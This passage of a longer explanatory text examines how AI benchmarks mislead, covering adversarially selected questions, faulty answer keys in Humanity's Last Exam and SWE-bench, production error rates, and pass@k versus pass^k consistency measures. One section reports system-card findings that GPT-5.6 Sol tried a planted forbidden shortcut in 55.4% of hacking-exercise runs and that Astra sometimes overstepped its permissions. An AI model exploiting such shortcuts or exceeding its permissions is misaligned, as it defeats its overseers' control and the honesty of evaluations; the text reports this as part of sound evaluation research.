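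Choosing questions because models fail them also makes the models look more overconfident than they are. Phan and colleagues had each model state its confidence and found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where it claims to be 80% sure, but if a tester keeps only the ones it got wrong, it will score zero on them while still claiming 80%. Models that weren't used to choose the questions were also badly overconfident, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

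The result supports "can't reliably" for the models in the table on these 2,500 questions, with the prompt and settings used. It doesn't support a claim about academic questions in general, since models of the same generation scored over 90% on MMLU.

Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Models got much better at these questions in under two years. Tools make some difference, and the questions have been public since January 2025, but a rise from single digits to 74% is far too large to be a side effect of filtering the questions against earlier models.

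### How selection gathers faulty questions

Every large test contains some questions with a wrong answer key. If a model answers such a question correctly, the grader marks the answer wrong, and the filter keeps the faulty question as a hard one.

Suppose 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and a model solves 95% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it will fail about 48 sound ones, and the grader will also mark it wrong on the 50 faulty ones. Just over half of its recorded failures are then errors in the test. In general, if $f$ is the share of faulty questions and $a$ is the model's accuracy on sound ones, the share of failures that come from faulty questions is

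$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-a)}$$

This assumes that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. With 5% of keys wrong, the share rises steeply as models improve:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Share of recorded failures that are faulty questions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

Filtering with several models makes this worse, because every model automatically fails a faulty question, while a sound question is kept only if all of them get it wrong. If two models each solve 95% of the sound questions and their errors are unrelated, more than 95% of the questions that both fail will be faulty.

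The models that filtered Humanity's Last Exam were much weaker than that on its subject matter, but the same process applied. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, nearly all of those 2,100 would have got past the models and made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. Reviewers could have caught them, but Phan and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that they didn't expect a reviewer to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

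### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, based on published literature. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

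Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which several experts assessed each question and its author could reply. They put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health, and at 15.4% for the whole public set. When they counted a question as disputed if even one expert objected, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They argue that one reviewer isn't enough, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of something that settled the matter, such as a decades-old paper.

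That is a good reason to distrust the highest figure. But if authors can defend their own questions, some bad ones may survive. Even by the lowest estimate, experts dispute about one answer in six or seven.

An audit of physics questions found a similar error rate. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well models check each other's reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected the 99 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had an exact answer and required several steps of physical reasoning. The official answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16 of them. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one about metal fatigue depended on the assumed maximum number of load cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would be marked wrong.

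Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 questions and corrected the answer key for 14 of them. Three leading models from spring 2026 got 65% of their answers right by the corrected key. If the models were as accurate on those 14 questions as on the rest, and never gave the original key's wrong answers, they would have scored only about 53% with the original key.

Faulty questions matter more now that models do well. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, so it failed 25.8% of the questions. If experts still disputed 15.4% of the questions and the model failed all of those, they would account for about 60% of its failures. This is an upper limit, because a disputed answer may be right and the organisers have kept correcting the test. They have also released a refined set of 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, reported in October 2026 that Claude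 Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this set, so many of the remaining failures are probably real.

### SWE-bench Verified

A test can develop this problem even if it wasn't adversarial at the start. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs and feature requests from public projects. A model gets the description and the code, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems before picking the 500. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models.

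OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. The other seven had various other faults.

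The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had trouble with, and isn't an error rate for the whole test. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and the auditors didn't review the other 362. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, barely above the 80.9% the best models had reached. The 19% of problems that the best models still failed were therefore mostly bad questions, and didn't show the limit of what models could do in programming.

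Some models did pass the faulty problems. That should have been a warning, because a right answer to a problem nobody could solve from the description alone is better evidence of memory than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

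OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and that a separate panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken.

These faults don't all lower scores. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which leaves about 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, at least 56 of them must have counted as passes. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. An audit of only a model's failures will miss these errors.

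### Error rates on ordinary requests

A company that runs a chatbot can randomly sample requests from its logs and check how the model answers them. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the share of factual claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error for GPT-5 and two older models.

A later test used prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations. The news site Aigazine took its results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2.

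| Model | Requests | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT traffic | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | ChatGPT traffic | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, main model | ChatGPT traffic | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | ChatGPT traffic | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Later test | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Later test | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Later test | 0.8% | 5.8% |

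GPT-4o also got 97.3% of the questions wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, while about 21% of its responses on ChatGPT traffic contained a major factual error. Selecting questions that models fail is only one reason for the gap. The exam also has graduate-level questions with a single exact answer, and the model could search the web in the traffic test. Still, nobody could have worked out either figure from the other.

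An error rate of 21% is still high enough to support "can't reliably" at any threshold a careful user would set for factual questions. It is better evidence for that claim than the exam result because it comes from questions people were asking.

Tests on samples of ordinary requests are hard to compare with each other, as the two rows for GPT-5 Thinking show. Between the first test and the second, its share of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The two tests must have differed in their prompts, their grading or both. It is reasonable to compare models within one test, but GPT-4o's 20.6% and GPT-5.2's 5.8% come from different tests and can be compared only very roughly.

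### Warnings in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's descriptions of its tests have become more careful. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a set of safety tests called Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced with ChatGPT agent. It created them because models were getting almost everything right on the old set. It described the new conversations as "representative of production data", which a reader could easily take to mean typical ones. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead described them as "representative of challenging examples from production data".

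OpenAI built these tests for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well, and the model's September 2026 card states, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The card gives a similar warning about tests for users under 18, which concentrate on difficult cases and rare risks.

The Astra card measures factual errors on real conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates on these will be much higher than in production. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but part of that advantage may come from how the conversations were selected. If some of them came from Sol's own users, Sol was tested again on questions it had already failed. A random sample of conversations would avoid this problem, and so would a matching set in which users had reported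 Astra's mistakes.

The card also has an example of how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking exercise and planted a shortcut that the model wasn't supposed to use. With its safeguards removed and its reasoning at the maximum setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI also simulated its own staff using Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra sometimes overstepped its permissions, but the rate was "very low". Sol got roughly twice as many serious flags, which is still far below 55.4%. The behaviours aren't identical, but someone who read only about the hacking exercise would badly overestimate how often Sol misbehaved in everyday programming.

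### What a sample of ordinary requests misses

Random samples are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 requests. A random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 3% chance of including a case. At ten million requests a day, the chatbot would give such advice about 100 times a day. An average error rate also gives a wrong film date the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

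Adversarial tests are better than samples of ordinary requests at finding rare but serious failures. OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, for example, use conversations in which no single message reveals the danger. Such conversations may be a tiny fraction of what people send, but a model has to handle them well because someone could be badly hurt if it fails.

The questions people naturally ask a product are also limited by what they believe it can do, as Bowman and Dahl point out. Someone who has seen a chatbot get two legal questions wrong may stop asking it legal questions, and its failures on them then disappear from the sample.

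A model's overall failure rate can change because users change what they ask. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are easy ones that the model fails 1% of the time, and 100 are hard ones that it fails 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is 4.9%. If users give up on the hard requests, it drops to 1%, though the model is no better than before. Now suppose a new version halves both failure rates, but users trust it enough that 400 of their 1,000 requests are hard. The overall rate rises to 8.3%.

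Replaying old requests through a new model, as OpenAI did in its coding simulation, keeps the mix of requests fixed, so the comparison between versions is fair. But it can't show what people will ask once they have the new model. OpenAI also says its staff's work differs from its customers', so it treats the simulation more as evidence about risk inside the company than outside it.

A sample of requests also represents only the population it was drawn from. A firm that wants a model to check its invoices learns little from the model's average error rate on ChatGPT requests, few of which involve checking invoices. It would learn more by testing the model on 300 of its own invoices, drawn at random. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations and have to rely on what OpenAI publishes, whereas anyone can test a model on the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

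### Choosing between them

A low score on an adversarial test supports "can't perfectly" for the wider task, provided enough of the questions are sound, and "can't reliably" for the test's own questions. It doesn't give a failure rate for anything else. That requires a sample of typical cases, and the rate applies only to the kind of use the sample came from.

Adversarial tests are better than samples of ordinary requests for finding weaknesses. A developer who wants to improve a model learns more from 500 questions that the model fails than from 500 that it mostly gets right. A high score on an adversarial test can also be strong evidence of new ability, for example when a model answers 74% of the questions that defeated the leading models of two years earlier, as long as it hasn't memorised the answers. The operator of the drug-dose system would want both a deliberate search for cases where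 a mistake could kill someone and a random sample to estimate how many mistakes to expect each day.

An adversarial test can also help rank models, if none of them was used in the filtering or is closely related to one that was. For models that already exist, Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition without the filter. Testers look for valid questions that each model fails, and the organisers compare how hard this is for each model. If the same testers need five tries on average to find a question that one model fails and 50 for another, the second is more robust against those testers, and neither model has to answer questions chosen because the other failed them.

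## Repeated trials: right once, right usually, right every time

If a model tries each of a firm's invoices only once and gets 90% of them right, the firm has to repeat the test to learn whether the failures are random or consistent. The model may have a 90% chance of getting each invoice right, or it may always fail on the 10% with an unusual layout.

### Right at least once and right every time

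Pass@k counts at least one right answer in k attempts as a success, while pass^k (read as "pass hat k") requires all k to be right. If a model's success rate on item $i$ is $p_i$ and its attempts are independent, averaging over $M$ items gives

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^{\,k}$$

When k is 1, both equal the ordinary first-attempt score. They separate as k grows, by an amount that depends on how the failures are spread over the items:

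| Success rates | First attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every item | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 100% on four-fifths of items, 50% on the rest | 90% | 98.75% | 81% |
| 100% on nine-tenths of items, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

As the number of attempts k grows, pass@k approaches the share of items that the model ever gets right, and pass^k approaches the share that it never gets wrong. The difference between them is the share that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

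A high pass@k can be misleading. Someone guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, so a tester has to compare pass@16 with a guesser's pass@16, not with 25%. Pass@k also overstates what a user gets unless the user can pick out the right answer. Programmers often can, by running the code. HumanEval, OpenAI's test of 164 Python problems, uses pass@k and counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs passes its tests (Caballar and Stryker, 2026, *What Is HumanEval?*). But an accountant given four different totals for one invoice still has to work out which is correct.

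### Customer service and the origin of pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where a company needs every customer with the same request to get the right result. The benchmark has 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 in a simulated airline. The tested model can look up and change the company's records, and a second language model plays the customer.

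In one of the shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she asks how much each would save. The model passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the records, and tells her both amounts. The rest of the conversation can vary.

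GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and about 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 in the shop, the rate at which it completed a task on all eight attempts, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always completed the same 61% of tasks and failed the rest. So GPT-4o handled some tasks dependably and others erratically, which the single-attempt score couldn't have shown.

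GPT-4o may not have caused all of the inconsistency. The simulated customer's messages also vary between attempts, and a customer who leaves something out can cause a failure. On the other hand, a model could pass even if it broke the shop's rules by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

Yao and colleagues also used repeated trials to check the test itself. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it never or almost never completed, because repeated failure by a capable model may mean that the task's instructions are ambiguous.

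To estimate pass^k, a tester needs at least k attempts at each item and should preferably have more. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at an item were right, Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures for that item as

$$\text{pass}^k:\ \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k:\ 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over the items. The left-hand formula gives the share of all possible choices of k attempts, out of the n recorded, in which every attempt was right. Suppose a model gets an item right five times out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is one-third. The obvious shortcut, raising 5/6 to the fourth power, gives 48%. On average the shortcut makes a model look more consistent than it is.

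### Comparing consistency between tests

Other test makers have adopted the measure. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt score to get a measure of consistency. With independent attempts, this ratio has a simple meaning:

$$\frac{\text{pass}^k}{\text{pass@}1}=P(\text{the next } k-1 \text{ attempts succeed}\mid \text{one attempt succeeded})$$

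For GPT-4o in the shop, the ratio is about 0.41 at k = 8. If the model completed a randomly chosen task once, there was about a 41% chance that it would also complete that task on all of the next seven attempts. A model can have a high ratio and still fail most tasks. If it always completes the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest, it has a perfect ratio of 1.

These numbers also depend on what counts as a success. *T1-Bench* (2026), another test of models that use tools, passes a conversation only if the model makes all the expected tool calls, with the expected details and outputs. A model that reaches the same result with different tool calls on one attempt in four will look inconsistent on that test. Yao and colleagues would probably pass that attempt, because they check the final records.

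Newer models still show large gaps. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates an in-car voice assistant with 58 tools for tasks such as navigation and charging. Some requests are ambiguous, so the assistant has to ask the driver or look something up before acting. Even the leading models tested completed fewer than half of these ambiguous tasks consistently, mainly because they acted too early.

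Companies have begun to advertise results for repeated trials. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, right on all five attempts. Its single-attempt score could be anywhere from 62.5% to 91%. It would be 62.5% if Astra were perfectly consistent, always right or always wrong on a given question, and 91% if its success rate were the same on every question. A model at one end of that range would be a very different tool for an analyst from a model at the other.

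### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests measure the hardest thing a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

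Each family starts from one question, called the seed. The other three prompts change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues collected embarrassing failures that had spread on X and Reddit and used them to list basic skills. They then wrote new seeds, each testing one skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. It also had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

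Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives further details of the scoring. Each of 18 models tried every prompt six times, with no web search, code or extra instructions. The main measure, family pass^4, requires 16 right answers out of 16, four on each of the four prompts in a family. If $p_{fj}$ is a model's success rate on prompt $j$ of family $f$, and its attempts are independent, then

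$$\text{family pass}^4=\frac{1}{136}\sum_{f=1}^{136}\ \prod_{j=1}^{4}p_{fj}^{\,4}$$

This is so strict that a model with a 97% success rate on every prompt would score only 61%. The lenient counterpart is family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. A single right answer among the 16 would fit that description, so a score of 100% guarantees only that the model got at least one answer right in every family.

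The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score at 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon had 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, had 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts. If its errors had been equally likely on every prompt, its family pass^4 would have been about 70%. It was 92.4%, so Astra must have made most of its errors in a few families. Six attempts at 544 prompts come to 3,264 answers, of which about 72 were wrong. If Kelly and colleagues estimate the measure as Yao and colleagues do, a model loses at least two-thirds of its credit for a family when it gets a single answer wrong, so the 72 errors fell in roughly 10 to 16 of the 136 families. Astra got at least one answer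 in six or so wrong on average in these families, and made no mistakes in the other 120 or more.

People often argue that small error rates add up when a model works through many steps without supervision. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most long tasks for this reason. At 97% accuracy per step, a 23-step task is more likely to fail than succeed, provided that every step is equally risky and nobody corrects a mistake. But if the model's errors are concentrated in a few kinds of step, it can run much longer on a task that avoids them and will go wrong much sooner on a task that repeats one of them. Someone designing the task needs to know which steps those are, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

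Errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts included an image. By those figures, the models were wrong about twice as often on prompts with images as on prompts without. More reasoning time also helped much less with images than with text.

Because the prompts in a family are so similar, Kelly and colleagues calculate the scores' margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single prompts. With only 136 families, the margin on Astra's 92.4% is four or five points either way, by a simple calculation.

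### What the exam leaves open about everyday tasks

The leading models' error rates of 2% to 4% on this exam don't measure how often they get everyday questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues dropped every seed that all five panel models answered correctly on all four attempts. This is a mild form of adversarial selection. The panel made 20 attempts at each seed, so a question that every model failed 1% of the time had only an 18% chance of staying in. At a failure rate of 5% the chance was 64%, and at 20% it was almost 99%. The exam therefore contains fewer of the easiest questions than a random sample of easy questions would. Estimating the failure rate on all such questions would require knowing how many seeds the panel answered perfectly and how often each kind of question comes up in use.

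The filter is much less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where every panel model had to fail the questions with exact answers. Here one error in 20 attempts was enough, and that error could have happened by chance. The filter also applied only to the seeds, since the other three prompts in each family came afterwards. This helps explain why the scores are in the nineties rather than near zero.

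Choosing questions by failure may still have affected the ranking a little. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so Google's pair and Anthropic's pair each had eight chances to get a seed into the exam by failing it, and OpenAI's model had four. If new models inherit some weaknesses from older ones by the same company, OpenAI's new models had a slight advantage. The filter was mild, so it probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but small differences between companies deserve some caution. Future versions of the exam may select questions more strictly. Rojas reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to the public for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and that winning entries may go into later versions.

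The models are also hard to compare with people. Faisal reports that human raters got 90.8% right on a single attempt, which is worse than the top five models. A seed stayed in only if at least three of the four raters answered it correctly, so selection raised the human score while it lowered the models' scores. People also make mistakes, and because each rater's score comes from single attempts, it can't show how many people would get the same 16 answers right.

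For GPT-6.2 Astra, the results support "can't perfectly" on these 544 prompts without tools. They also support "can't reliably" if reliability means 16 right answers out of 16 on at least 95% of families, although the margin of error makes that a close call. They don't support "can't" for any family.

### Whether a failure comes back

A failed attempt is more worrying if the next attempt is likely to fail as well. The chance that a failure will recur on all of the next k − 1 attempts also follows from the two kinds of score:

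$$P(\text{the next } k-1 \text{ attempts fail}\mid\text{one attempt failed})=\frac{1-\text{pass@}k}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

When the model with a 90% success rate on every item fails an item, it has only a 1% chance of failing that item on both of the next two attempts, while the model that always fails the same tenth of items is certain to fail both.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, provide data on this from a test of causal reasoning. Each task comes with an invented story and usually a data set to analyse. One story describes a subsidy that encourages farmers to irrigate, and asks which variables an analyst must leave out when estimating the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. In some tasks the data can't answer the question, and the model should decline to give an estimate. Twelve models took a 100-task exam three times. Of those tasks, 34 had answers that were simply right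 or wrong and were the same for every model:

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed all three runs | Passed one or two | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 14 | 13 | 7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same average pass rate, but Opus is more likely to fail the same task repeatedly. When Opus failed a task on one run, it also failed the other two runs about 63% of the time, compared with about 31% for GPT-5.5. These figures depend on only a handful of tasks, but a harder exam with 97 such tasks showed the same difference. GPT-5.5 passed 62 of them on all three runs and Opus passed 60, but GPT-5.5 failed only nine on every run, while Opus failed 21.

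A user would get more out of retrying GPT-5.5, provided they could recognise the right answer. That condition is a limitation here because some of the tasks ask only for a yes or no. A coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time, so GPT-5.5 may have been guessing on a task it passed once or twice.

Leban and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Tool problems, such as a program crashing or running out of time, were the least common and rarely recurred when the model started again. Mistakes in data science recurred the most. This makes sense because a crash may depend on one badly typed command, while a model that picks an unsuitable method for noisy measurements will probably pick it again. So a tester who sees a crash should rerun the task before concluding anything about what the model can do.

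Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. Some of Claude Fable 5.1's failures on the first exam were refusals by its provider's safety system, which can block the same task every time whether or not the model can do the statistics. A question's wording can also cause repeated wrong answers, as with the car wash question, which 33 of 53 models failed in all ten trials.

Leban and colleagues ran three models ten times on each of 45 tasks to look beyond three runs. GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k hardly differed as k increased, so retrying made little difference to its results. By k = 5, GLM 5.3 and a small Qwen model had a pass@k close to Astra's but a much lower pass^k. Someone who kept only the best of each model's five attempts would have thought the three models nearly equal.

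Some tasks asked for a numerical estimate, which is rarely exactly right, so Leban and colleagues compared the best and worst of k attempts. The best estimate was very close to the truth for all three models, and the worst was typically about ten times further away. A minority of attempts produced most of the large errors. In such cases, a user who doesn't know the answer can often avoid large errors by asking several times and taking the median.

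### Pass marks between once and always

Many uses require more than one success but can tolerate some failures, so Meincke and colleagues scored GPT-4o at three pass marks on science questions they asked 100 times each. It got about 30% of the questions right all 100 times, another 6% at least 90 times and another 11% at least 51 times. It was right no more than half the time on the remaining 53%. A single average would not show how few questions fell in the middle.

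If a model is right on more than half of its attempts at a question, the majority answer will almost always be right given enough attempts. But if it usually gives one particular wrong answer, more attempts make the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

Even 100 attempts leave some doubt about questions where a model's success rate is close to a pass mark. A model with a true success rate of exactly 90% on a question will answer correctly in at least 90 of 100 attempts only 58% of the time. It will answer correctly in all 100 about three times in 100,000.

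METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar choice of threshold when it measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the success rate is still 80%. A simple curve of this kind is

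$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for $t$ gives $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Take an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a $\beta$ of 1. Its 80% horizon is two and a half hours, and its 99% horizon is about six minutes. "It can do ten-hour tasks" and "it can be trusted with six-minute tasks" would both be fair descriptions of this model, for people with different thresholds.

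The 99% figure would be hard to establish. It depends on a few failures among the shortest tasks, and one faulty task in a hundred would make it meaningless. A time horizon also combines differences between tasks with differences between attempts. A 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks could mean that the model completes half of the tasks every time, or that it completes each task half the time. Running a ten-hour task twice and keeping the better result would help only in the second case.

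### Which claim needs how many attempts

The number of attempts a tester needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable measure | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't" is false | pass@k above a guesser's pass@k | One success if the answer is hard to guess, otherwise enough to rule out luck |
| "Can't", for one way of asking | pass@k no better than guessing | Many per item: 100 failures in a row still allow a success rate of 3% |
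| "Can't reliably", on average | First-attempt score on typical cases | One at each of several hundred items |
| "Can't reliably", when every repeat has to work | pass^k | At least k at each item |
| "Can't perfectly" | Any valid failure | As many as it takes to find one |

A tester who only wants an average failure rate shouldn't spend the budget on repeats, because new items always give an estimate at least as precise. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 attempts, and the model always fails on the same 10% of items. One attempt at each of 1,000 random items gives a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points. Ten attempts at each of 100 items cost the same, but the margin is about six points, because the repeats add no information about other items. If the failures are instead purely random, the two designs are equally precise.

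Repeated trials are useful when the tester needs to know what kind of failure occurred, and often a few are enough. If the model in the invoice example got 30 of 300 invoices wrong, the firm could run those 30 once more. About three would fail again if the model had a 90% chance of getting each invoice right, whereas all 30 would fail again if the unusual layout was the problem.

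## Wording that provokes wrong answers, and how people do on it

If all 30 of the firm's failed invoices fail again, the firm knows that the failures are consistent but not what causes them. It could test its suspicion about the layout by typing the same figures into the usual form. If the model then gets them right, the layout was the problem.

Researchers often argue that a model lacks an ability by taking questions it answers well, changing only one feature that shouldn't matter, and comparing the scores. A drop shows that the model's success depended on that feature. It shows an inability only if the change added no new difficulty or ambiguity, so that anyone with the ability would do equally well on both versions. Researchers could check this by giving both versions to people, but they often don't.

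### Measuring a drop

*How many* answers change matters as well as the difference in scores. *TEMPER* (2026), which rewrites maths problems in emotional language, compares the two versions problem by problem. One of its tests, McNemar's, uses only the problems where the results differ. If the model gets $b$ problems right only in the original wording and $c$ right only in the new one, the test statistic is

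$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone pushes this statistic above 3.84 about one time in 20. Suppose a model's score on 1,000 problems falls from 850 to 830. If 20 right answers became wrong and nothing else changed, the statistic is 20, and the new wording almost certainly did harm. If 120 right answers became wrong and 100 wrong ones became right, the statistic is only 1.8. In that case the wording affects which problems the model solves, but there is no good evidence that it affects how many it solves.

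### Theory of mind: the bag of popcorn

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. One standard test for children uses a misleading container. A bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, reads the label. The child has to realise that Sam will expect chocolate.

In February 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that language models could pass such tests. Davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, solved 90% of the tasks as first written. Kosinski later tested GPT-4, which had not been released in February, and it solved 95% of the same tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

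In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of Kosinski's stories and altered each in four ways. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and John comes back. The model was davinci-003, and the right-hand column gives the probability of its wrong answer.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
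|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam expects chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam expects chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it's popcorn | Sam expects chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam expects chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks it's where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John thinks it's where he left it | 97% |
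| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it's where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it's where John left it | 99% |

These are confident errors, but the results were less consistent when Ullman asked about Sam's belief indirectly. With the transparent bag, Ullman had the model complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. It correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported chocolate ahead, and Ullman traced the reversal to an accidental double space in the prompt, which has nothing to do with what Sam believes.

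### Should a few failures outweigh many successes?

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that answered 100 multiplication problems such as 5 × 5 correctly but failed completely on 213 × 261 would average over 99%, yet the failure would suggest that it had memorised the small products and never learned to multiply.

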